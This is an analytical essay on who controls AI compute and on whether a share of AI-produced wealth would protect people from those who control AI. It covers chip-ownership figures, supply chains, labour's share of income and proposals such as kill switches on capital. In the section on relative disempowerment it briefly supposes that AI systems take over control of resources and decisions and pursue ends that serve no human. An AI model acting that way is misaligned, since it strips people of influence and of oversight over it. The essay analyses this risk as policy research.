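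Whether a developer's share of the world's chips matters, or only the amount, depends on what the chips are for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A million is only about 6% of the world total, but nobody needs a larger share to train a model of that size. A hospital that wants a model to read its scans only needs enough chips for that job, while a developer trying to build the best model in the world has to worry about how many its rivals can afford.

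### What these shares leave out

Companies that own chips often rent them to others, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in that count because they own very little of the computing power they use. Yet they were among the three largest users of computing power of the five developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025.

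| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world total. Epoch AI likewise thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Much of the rest goes to tasks like choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

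It isn't obvious whether the owners or the users of chips have more power. Anthropic rents chips mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google has its own developer, Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. Google might be able to hurt Anthropic by refusing to renew a contract. But Google would lose the rent, Anthropic could look for chips elsewhere, and a court might stop Google from breaking a contract early. By Emerson's account, the balance of power between them depends on how easily each could replace the other, which their shares of the chips don't measure.

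Controlling chips is also different from controlling the models that run on them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. An American company may own every chip in a data center where customers use a Chinese model. If the Chinese developer has published the model for anyone to download, the developer may have little control over what those customers do with it either.

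Governments can change what people are able to do with chips without owning any themselves. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that American export rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China. A ban on such rentals would leave everyone's share of chips unchanged at first, but a Chinese company that relied on renting abroad might be able to do much less.

Liu and Turobov (2026) conclude in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its operations establishes government control by itself. They compare the steps of AI production that a country's companies take part in with those that happen on its territory. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain but find only one on Swiss soil. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, but its own companies hold only one. Switzerland could order a Swiss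 company to stop selling something, and Vietnam could close a factory, but another government might also have a say in either case.

Epoch AI's figures on who owns chips leave out those smuggled into China. It estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

Suppliers may have the most power relative to their share. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. It isn't among the large owners of AI computing power, yet if it stopped work, hardly anyone could get new chips. American chipmakers, in turn, get just over 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has some 90% of the rare earths they need, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. If that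 5% includes a material that nobody else can supply in time, losing it could stop a factory, just as Tom's single vote could decide a motion.

A general breakdown in trade could hurt both China and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips, so it might suffer more even if it started the breakdown.

A country that loses access to new chips can still use its old ones. Suppose a country with 10% of the world's computing power could get no more for a year, while the world total grew 3.3-fold. Its share would fall to about 3%, but it could still run every model it ran before, and its hospitals could go on reading scans. But if it relied on those chips to defend its computers against a rival whose computing power was still growing, it might be in serious trouble by the end of the year.

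## Whether a share of AI-produced wealth would make its recipients safer

People who receive a share of AI-produced wealth without directing the AI could get richer every year and still be in danger, like the country that keeps its hospitals running while its rival pulls ahead in computing power.

1. How safe recipients are from controllers depends on how the two groups' capacities compare.
2. Controllers' capacity will grow faster than recipients' capacity.
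3. Neither defences nor institutions will make up for the difference.
4. So recipients will be no safer from controllers, however rich they become.

Few writers make the argument in this form. Those who come closest mostly defend its claims about growth and institutions, and assume that relative capacity determines who is safe.

The conclusion that the recipients are "no safer" also lacks a baseline for comparison. The table below compares three situations using the contest function that works like a raffle.

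| | Recipients | Controllers | Recipients' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After the growth, with a share | 200 | 8,000 | 2.4% |
| After the growth, if controllers keep the share | 20 | 8,180 | 0.24% |

Even if all three premises are true, recipients with a share are about ten times as likely to win as they would be without one, so they should still take the money. The argument shows at most that the money won't restore the position they had before the controllers pulled ahead.

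### Staying rich while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people keep a lot of wealth but gradually lose influence over the economy. Pay for human work falls towards zero as a share of national income, yet people live well on investments or government payments. AI systems control more of the world's resources and make more of the decisions. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve purposes that matter to no human, such as building vast computers for calculations nobody understands. In this version, the AI systems themselves may take the controllers' place.

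Kulveit and colleagues think people now keep economies and governments roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, and partly as a side effect of being useful as workers and customers. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so a system that ruined ordinary people would soon run short of both. If AI did the work, this protection would fade and strikes would lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented.

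*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates formal authority from effective influence. For example, shareholders who voted every year on a plan that only an AI system could understand would have authority over the company but hardly any influence. People often delegate decisions without losing influence, because they keep ways to change the rules or take the authority back. The paper therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

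Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers and describe only feedback loops that worsen the loss of influence. He expects organized resistance like that of the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. He also doubts that the loss would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

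Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But the screenwriters could put pressure on studios because studios needed scripts, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His examples are better evidence that people would fight while they still had something to withhold than that they would win once they had nothing left to withhold.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that taxes could reduce inequality and that the remedies for other problems are political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People may well keep the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would still have much effect.

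### Whether controllers would grow faster

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could concentrate wealth even if nobody seized anything. If human work earned a much smaller share of income, most income would go to the owners of capital and land. Everyone else would find it increasingly difficult to regain relative influence through hard work.

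They also give a toy model in which a small head start turns into a large lead. Two groups follow the same growth path, on which an economy's size at time t is e raised to the power tⁿ, but one group is further along by an amount of time c. Its economy is then larger than the other's by a factor of

R(t) = e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ)

If n is 1, both economies grow at a constant rate, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. With c at 1, the leader stays about 2.7 times as large. If n is 2, the growth rate keeps rising, and the leader is about 20 times as large at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2. The group behind makes no mistakes in this model. It stays one unit of time behind the leader, but when n is 2, both economies grow by a larger factor in each successive unit, so the ratio between them keeps rising.

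Growth may not keep speeding up in this way, but *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that owners could pull ahead even if it doesn't. Until now, they argue, rich people who accumulated capital have also helped workers, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As hammers become plentiful, their owners earn less from each one and workers earn more. Robots that can work without people would end this effect, and nearly all income could go to the robots' owners.

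Among the owners, the wealth of the richest would tend to grow fastest, since they save more and can buy investments that small savers can't. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, which most people cannot invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a somewhat different prediction, made in an essay on another blog, No Set Gauge. In that essay, AI takes over even the work of founding companies, so nobody can rise through talent or effort. Everyone has about equally good AI investment advice and earns about the same return, so the distribution of wealth stops changing. If so, the controllers' wealth would not grow faster than that of recipients who owned capital and reinvested it. The recipients in the running example fall behind because they receive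 a share that grows only tenfold.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he explains that capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100%. Labour's share would vanish only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital kept earning enough to attract new savings however much of it there was. He doubts that capital could do this for ever, because land might run short and because fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors expect to be compensated for that loss.

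However, controllers' income can grow faster than workers' even if labour's share doesn't vanish. Suppose national income rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers' income rises fivefold, from 60 to 300, but owners' income rises more than seventeenfold, from 40 to 700. Albrecht thinks a case much like this is possible, and it would be enough to support the premise.

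Today's owners of capital may not be the ones who pull ahead. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that aristocrats owned most of the capital, mainly land, when the Industrial Revolution began, yet industrialists who started with much less overtook them. Some readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich. Another argued that the comparison fails if AI systems faithfully serve their owners, because the aristocrats would have kept their position if they had had their own share of industrialists devoted to enriching them.

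If the essay is right, recipients would be little safer. The present controllers might lose their lead, but probably to new controllers. A recipient whose share consisted of stock in today's companies could fall behind along with those companies.

### Whether the gap would put recipients in danger

A widening gap doesn't always make the weaker side less safe. Recipients might have a deterrent that works however far behind they fall, or controllers might have too little to gain from an attack, as Drexler hopes.

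The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Drago and Laine, disputes the hope that abundance will make powerful people content. They accept that abundance would soften competition, but think that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point. Tensions between countries have risen recently although the world has never been richer. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects abundance to end conflict, but it doesn't show that controllers would fight over what the recipients own. They might if they wanted the same land or energy.

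The recipients' safety also depends on whether the controllers act together. Astral Codex Ten suggests that several AI companies might hold one another in a stalemate, so no group could form a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. Suppose the controllers' 8,000 units belong to eight rivals with 1,000 each. Each rival is then five times as strong as the recipients instead of forty times, and any rival that used up its strength on them would be exposed to the other seven. The recipients should therefore worry about agreements between controllers as well as the controllers' total wealth.

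### Whether anyone would still need the recipients

Institutions could protect recipients even if the controllers united, as long as someone kept enforcing the rules. Drago and Laine doubt that powerful people would keep supporting such institutions. Like Davidson and his co-authors, Drago and Laine expect AI to reduce the need for workers and soldiers. They argue that governments and companies would then lose much of their reason to want ordinary people healthy, educated and fairly free.

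In one of Drago and Laine's historical examples, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot riders could use bronze weapons, and power became concentrated. Iron later let whole armies of ordinary men arm themselves, and power spread out again. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives, but expect the incentives to shape societies in the long run.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar outcome as a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but extreme. Carvalho argues that AI and robots could end the mutual dependence between owners and workers, leaving elites with no incentive to support a basic income. In his account, industrial countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. If he is right, workers got their pensions partly because they posed a threat, and people who received a share of AI-produced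 wealth without posing one would lack that advantage.

Drago and Laine compare the danger with the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments. Rulers who live on oil money don't depend on taxes from productive citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have received a good deal of the oil wealth but have little say in government.

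Researchers disagree about whether oil causes bad government. *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* calls the resource curse a red herring, finding that poor institutions make countries dependent on resources and that abundant resources help growth and institutions. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, some studies suggest that countries are immune to the curse if they had fairly good institutions before they found resources. MUSE Initiative's *Explaining why the economies of many autocracies rely on natural resources* describes a book that also traces bad politics in oil states to institutions that predate the oil.

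These findings weaken the analogy and suggest that established democracies might cope well with AI wealth. But every oil state has still needed people to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so none of these studies could include a government that needed hardly anyone.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) gives the best evidence against the claim that support depends on usefulness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here includes robots that can do physical work.) Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including disabled people, the destitute and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho think nothing makes it impossible to continue such payments indefinitely. If one rich citizen cheats on her taxes, the others in effect punish her by funding the courts that make her pay, and they keep paying to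 avoid the same punishment.

Pensioners show that people can be secure without being useful to employers or rulers. But they have protections that recipients might lack. Pensioners are a large group of voters in countries that still depend on voters' work, and most workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas controllers would not expect to become recipients. Disabled people are a closer comparison, since many have never had much economic leverage. But they too live among voters who could become disabled.

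Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep high earnings, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is also fairly likely that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats more heavily than they tax the rich today.

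The controllers' ability to leave is a serious obstacle. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of machinery in two countries and one raises its taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that if she puts all her new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much there after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. They expect full automation to speed up such moves, since robot factories don't need local workers. They think taxing capital would require strong international cooperation.

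*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that elections won't be enough and recommends permanent assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. This has a real advantage, because members wouldn't have election campaigns for controllers to fund. But an assembly, like a parliament, still needs someone to carry out its decisions.

### A share of the income or control of the machines

Proposals to share AI wealth differ in how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. Trammell and Ho rank five possibilities from least control to most.

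| Arrangement | What recipients control | How they might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone | Votes for lawmakers who tax and regulate companies | Lawmakers stop paying, or companies leave |
| Sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that pays out dividends | Votes for a government that also owns shares | Officials run the fund for someone else's benefit |
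| Universal basic capital, assets that each person owns | Their own shares and dividends, and often votes at company meetings | Companies or courts ignore small owners |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Devices that can redirect, shut down or destroy equipment | Controllers disable the switches or replace the equipment |

The last column is an addition to Trammell and Ho's ordering, which is itself rough. They note that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than they would have as millions of scattered shareholders. One clear advantage of shares over a basic income is that their owners can still receive dividends if the company moves abroad, whereas a government may then find the company hard to tax.

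Trammell and Ho include philanthropy mainly to show how weak a promise can be. Robot owners might all give generously because each wants the others' cooperation and must give to get it. But the owners could renegotiate this bargain without including the recipients.

In the running example, a share of income and a share of control make the recipients equally rich until there is a dispute. Suppose the recipients own 20 of their 200 units, and the other 180 come from payments that the controllers can stop. In a dispute, the controllers stop paying and keep the 180 units, so the recipients have 20 units against 8,180, a ratio of 1 to 409. If the recipients instead own and direct machines worth 180 units, they keep all 200, and the ratio stays at 1 to 40.

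Legal ownership may not be enough for the recipients to keep their 200 units. If the controllers supply the AI that runs the recipients' machines and can switch it off remotely, they can return the recipients to 20 units at any time. Kill switches would give people the reverse power to turn off capital, which Trammell and Ho compare to workers withholding their labour in a strike. They admit that the proposal may sound cartoonish and that building ways to destroy vital equipment would carry immense risks.

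Suppose half of the controllers' production depends on the recipients' machines. If the recipients shut those machines down, the controllers would fall from 8,000 units to 4,000, and the recipients would fall from 200 to 20. The controllers would then have 200 times as much as the recipients, up from 40 times, so a shutdown wouldn't help the recipients win a fight. Threatening one might prevent a fight, though, because the controllers could gain at most 200 units by taking everything the recipients have and would lose 4,000 if the recipients carried out the threat.

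This protection lasts only while the controllers need those particular machines. If they could build replacements for 180 units, about 2% of what they have, they would have a strong reason to do so. Switches on equipment that is hard to replace would therefore protect people much better than a larger number of switches on ordinary robots. The recipients would also have to agree on when to use them, because two hundred owners who each had to act alone might give in one by one.

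Trammell and Patel suggest that "real power" may come from being necessary for production or from being able to cause enough destruction, and that many people may keep the second kind after losing the first. They want ordinary people to have enough destructive power to demand a say in laws, but not enough to devastate the world. That limit seems hard to set, because a weapon that could deter the controllers would probably also endanger the recipients' neighbours, and a single reckless owner might use it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also endorses Jan Kulveit's objection that people's share of useful capability for violence would fall towards zero along with their share of capital.

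People could also use a basic income to buy control, for instance by saving up for shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why recipients might buy too little. Some would save badly, and small investors might have trouble managing their holdings or acting together. The reason that matters most for safety is that widely held capital protects everyone, including people who own none. If voting shares cost 5% more than shares without votes, each recipient can reason that her few votes won't change anything and buy the cheaper kind. If they all do this, the controllers will have all the votes.

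### Safe from want but not from controllers

Even if their wealth makes recipients no safer from controllers, it still protects them from illness and want.

Suppose a recipient once had a 5% chance of dying from illness or want over a decade and a 1% chance of being killed by the controllers. After the growth, the first risk falls to 1% and the second rises to 3%. Her total risk falls from about 6% to about 4%, even though her risk from the controllers triples. But controllers who turned on the recipients might harm all of them in the same year, whereas illness leaves survivors who can look after the children of the dead and rebuild.

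Mowshowitz would happily accept a future in which he had a thousand times what he has now and no longer aged, even if other people owned galaxies. His acceptance depends on a stable political order, and he grants that the good counterargument is that great wealth soon becomes power. He also thinks payments to people with no leverage are charity, even if a government makes them. Recipients may live very well on charity, but they have less reason than owners to expect it to continue.

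People who fall behind in relative wealth can also become poorer in absolute terms. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If recipients' income rose tenfold while the price of food and housing rose twentyfold, they could afford only half as much of either, even if entertainment became much cheaper. The controllers' faster growth would then remove even the recipients' protection against hunger, without anyone attacking them.

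### What would count for or against the argument

The premise about growth is the easiest to check. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century. The premise would look doubtful if that share held steady while AI took over much more work, or if it fell but ordinary people came to own far more of the capital. A steep fall with no change in ownership would support the premise.

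To test whether governments' support for citizens depends on those citizens' usefulness, researchers could follow countries as their governments came to rely on taxing AI companies instead of wages. They should compare countries that had similar institutions beforehand, since the studies of oil suggest that older institutions explain much of the difference. If citizens in the countries with the most AI revenue kept their pensions and could still vote governments out, that would seriously weaken Drago and Laine's argument. Researchers could run a smaller test in Alaska, which pays its residents dividends from a state fund, by examining what happens to the dividend when politicians want the money for something else and whether residents manage to defend it.

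Controllers who still need workers have a reason to keep paying them, so years of on-time payments don't show what would happen once that need had gone. Continued elections don't show that the winners can make controllers do anything. We would learn more if a government forced controllers to accept a large loss that they had openly opposed and could have avoided by moving abroad.

By the time anyone can observe how controllers treat people they don't need, those people may be unable to change the arrangement. For this reason, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing a token tax before governments lose their incentive to do so. Trammell and Ho likewise advise people to use new ways to distribute control before the politically feasible options begin to shrink.
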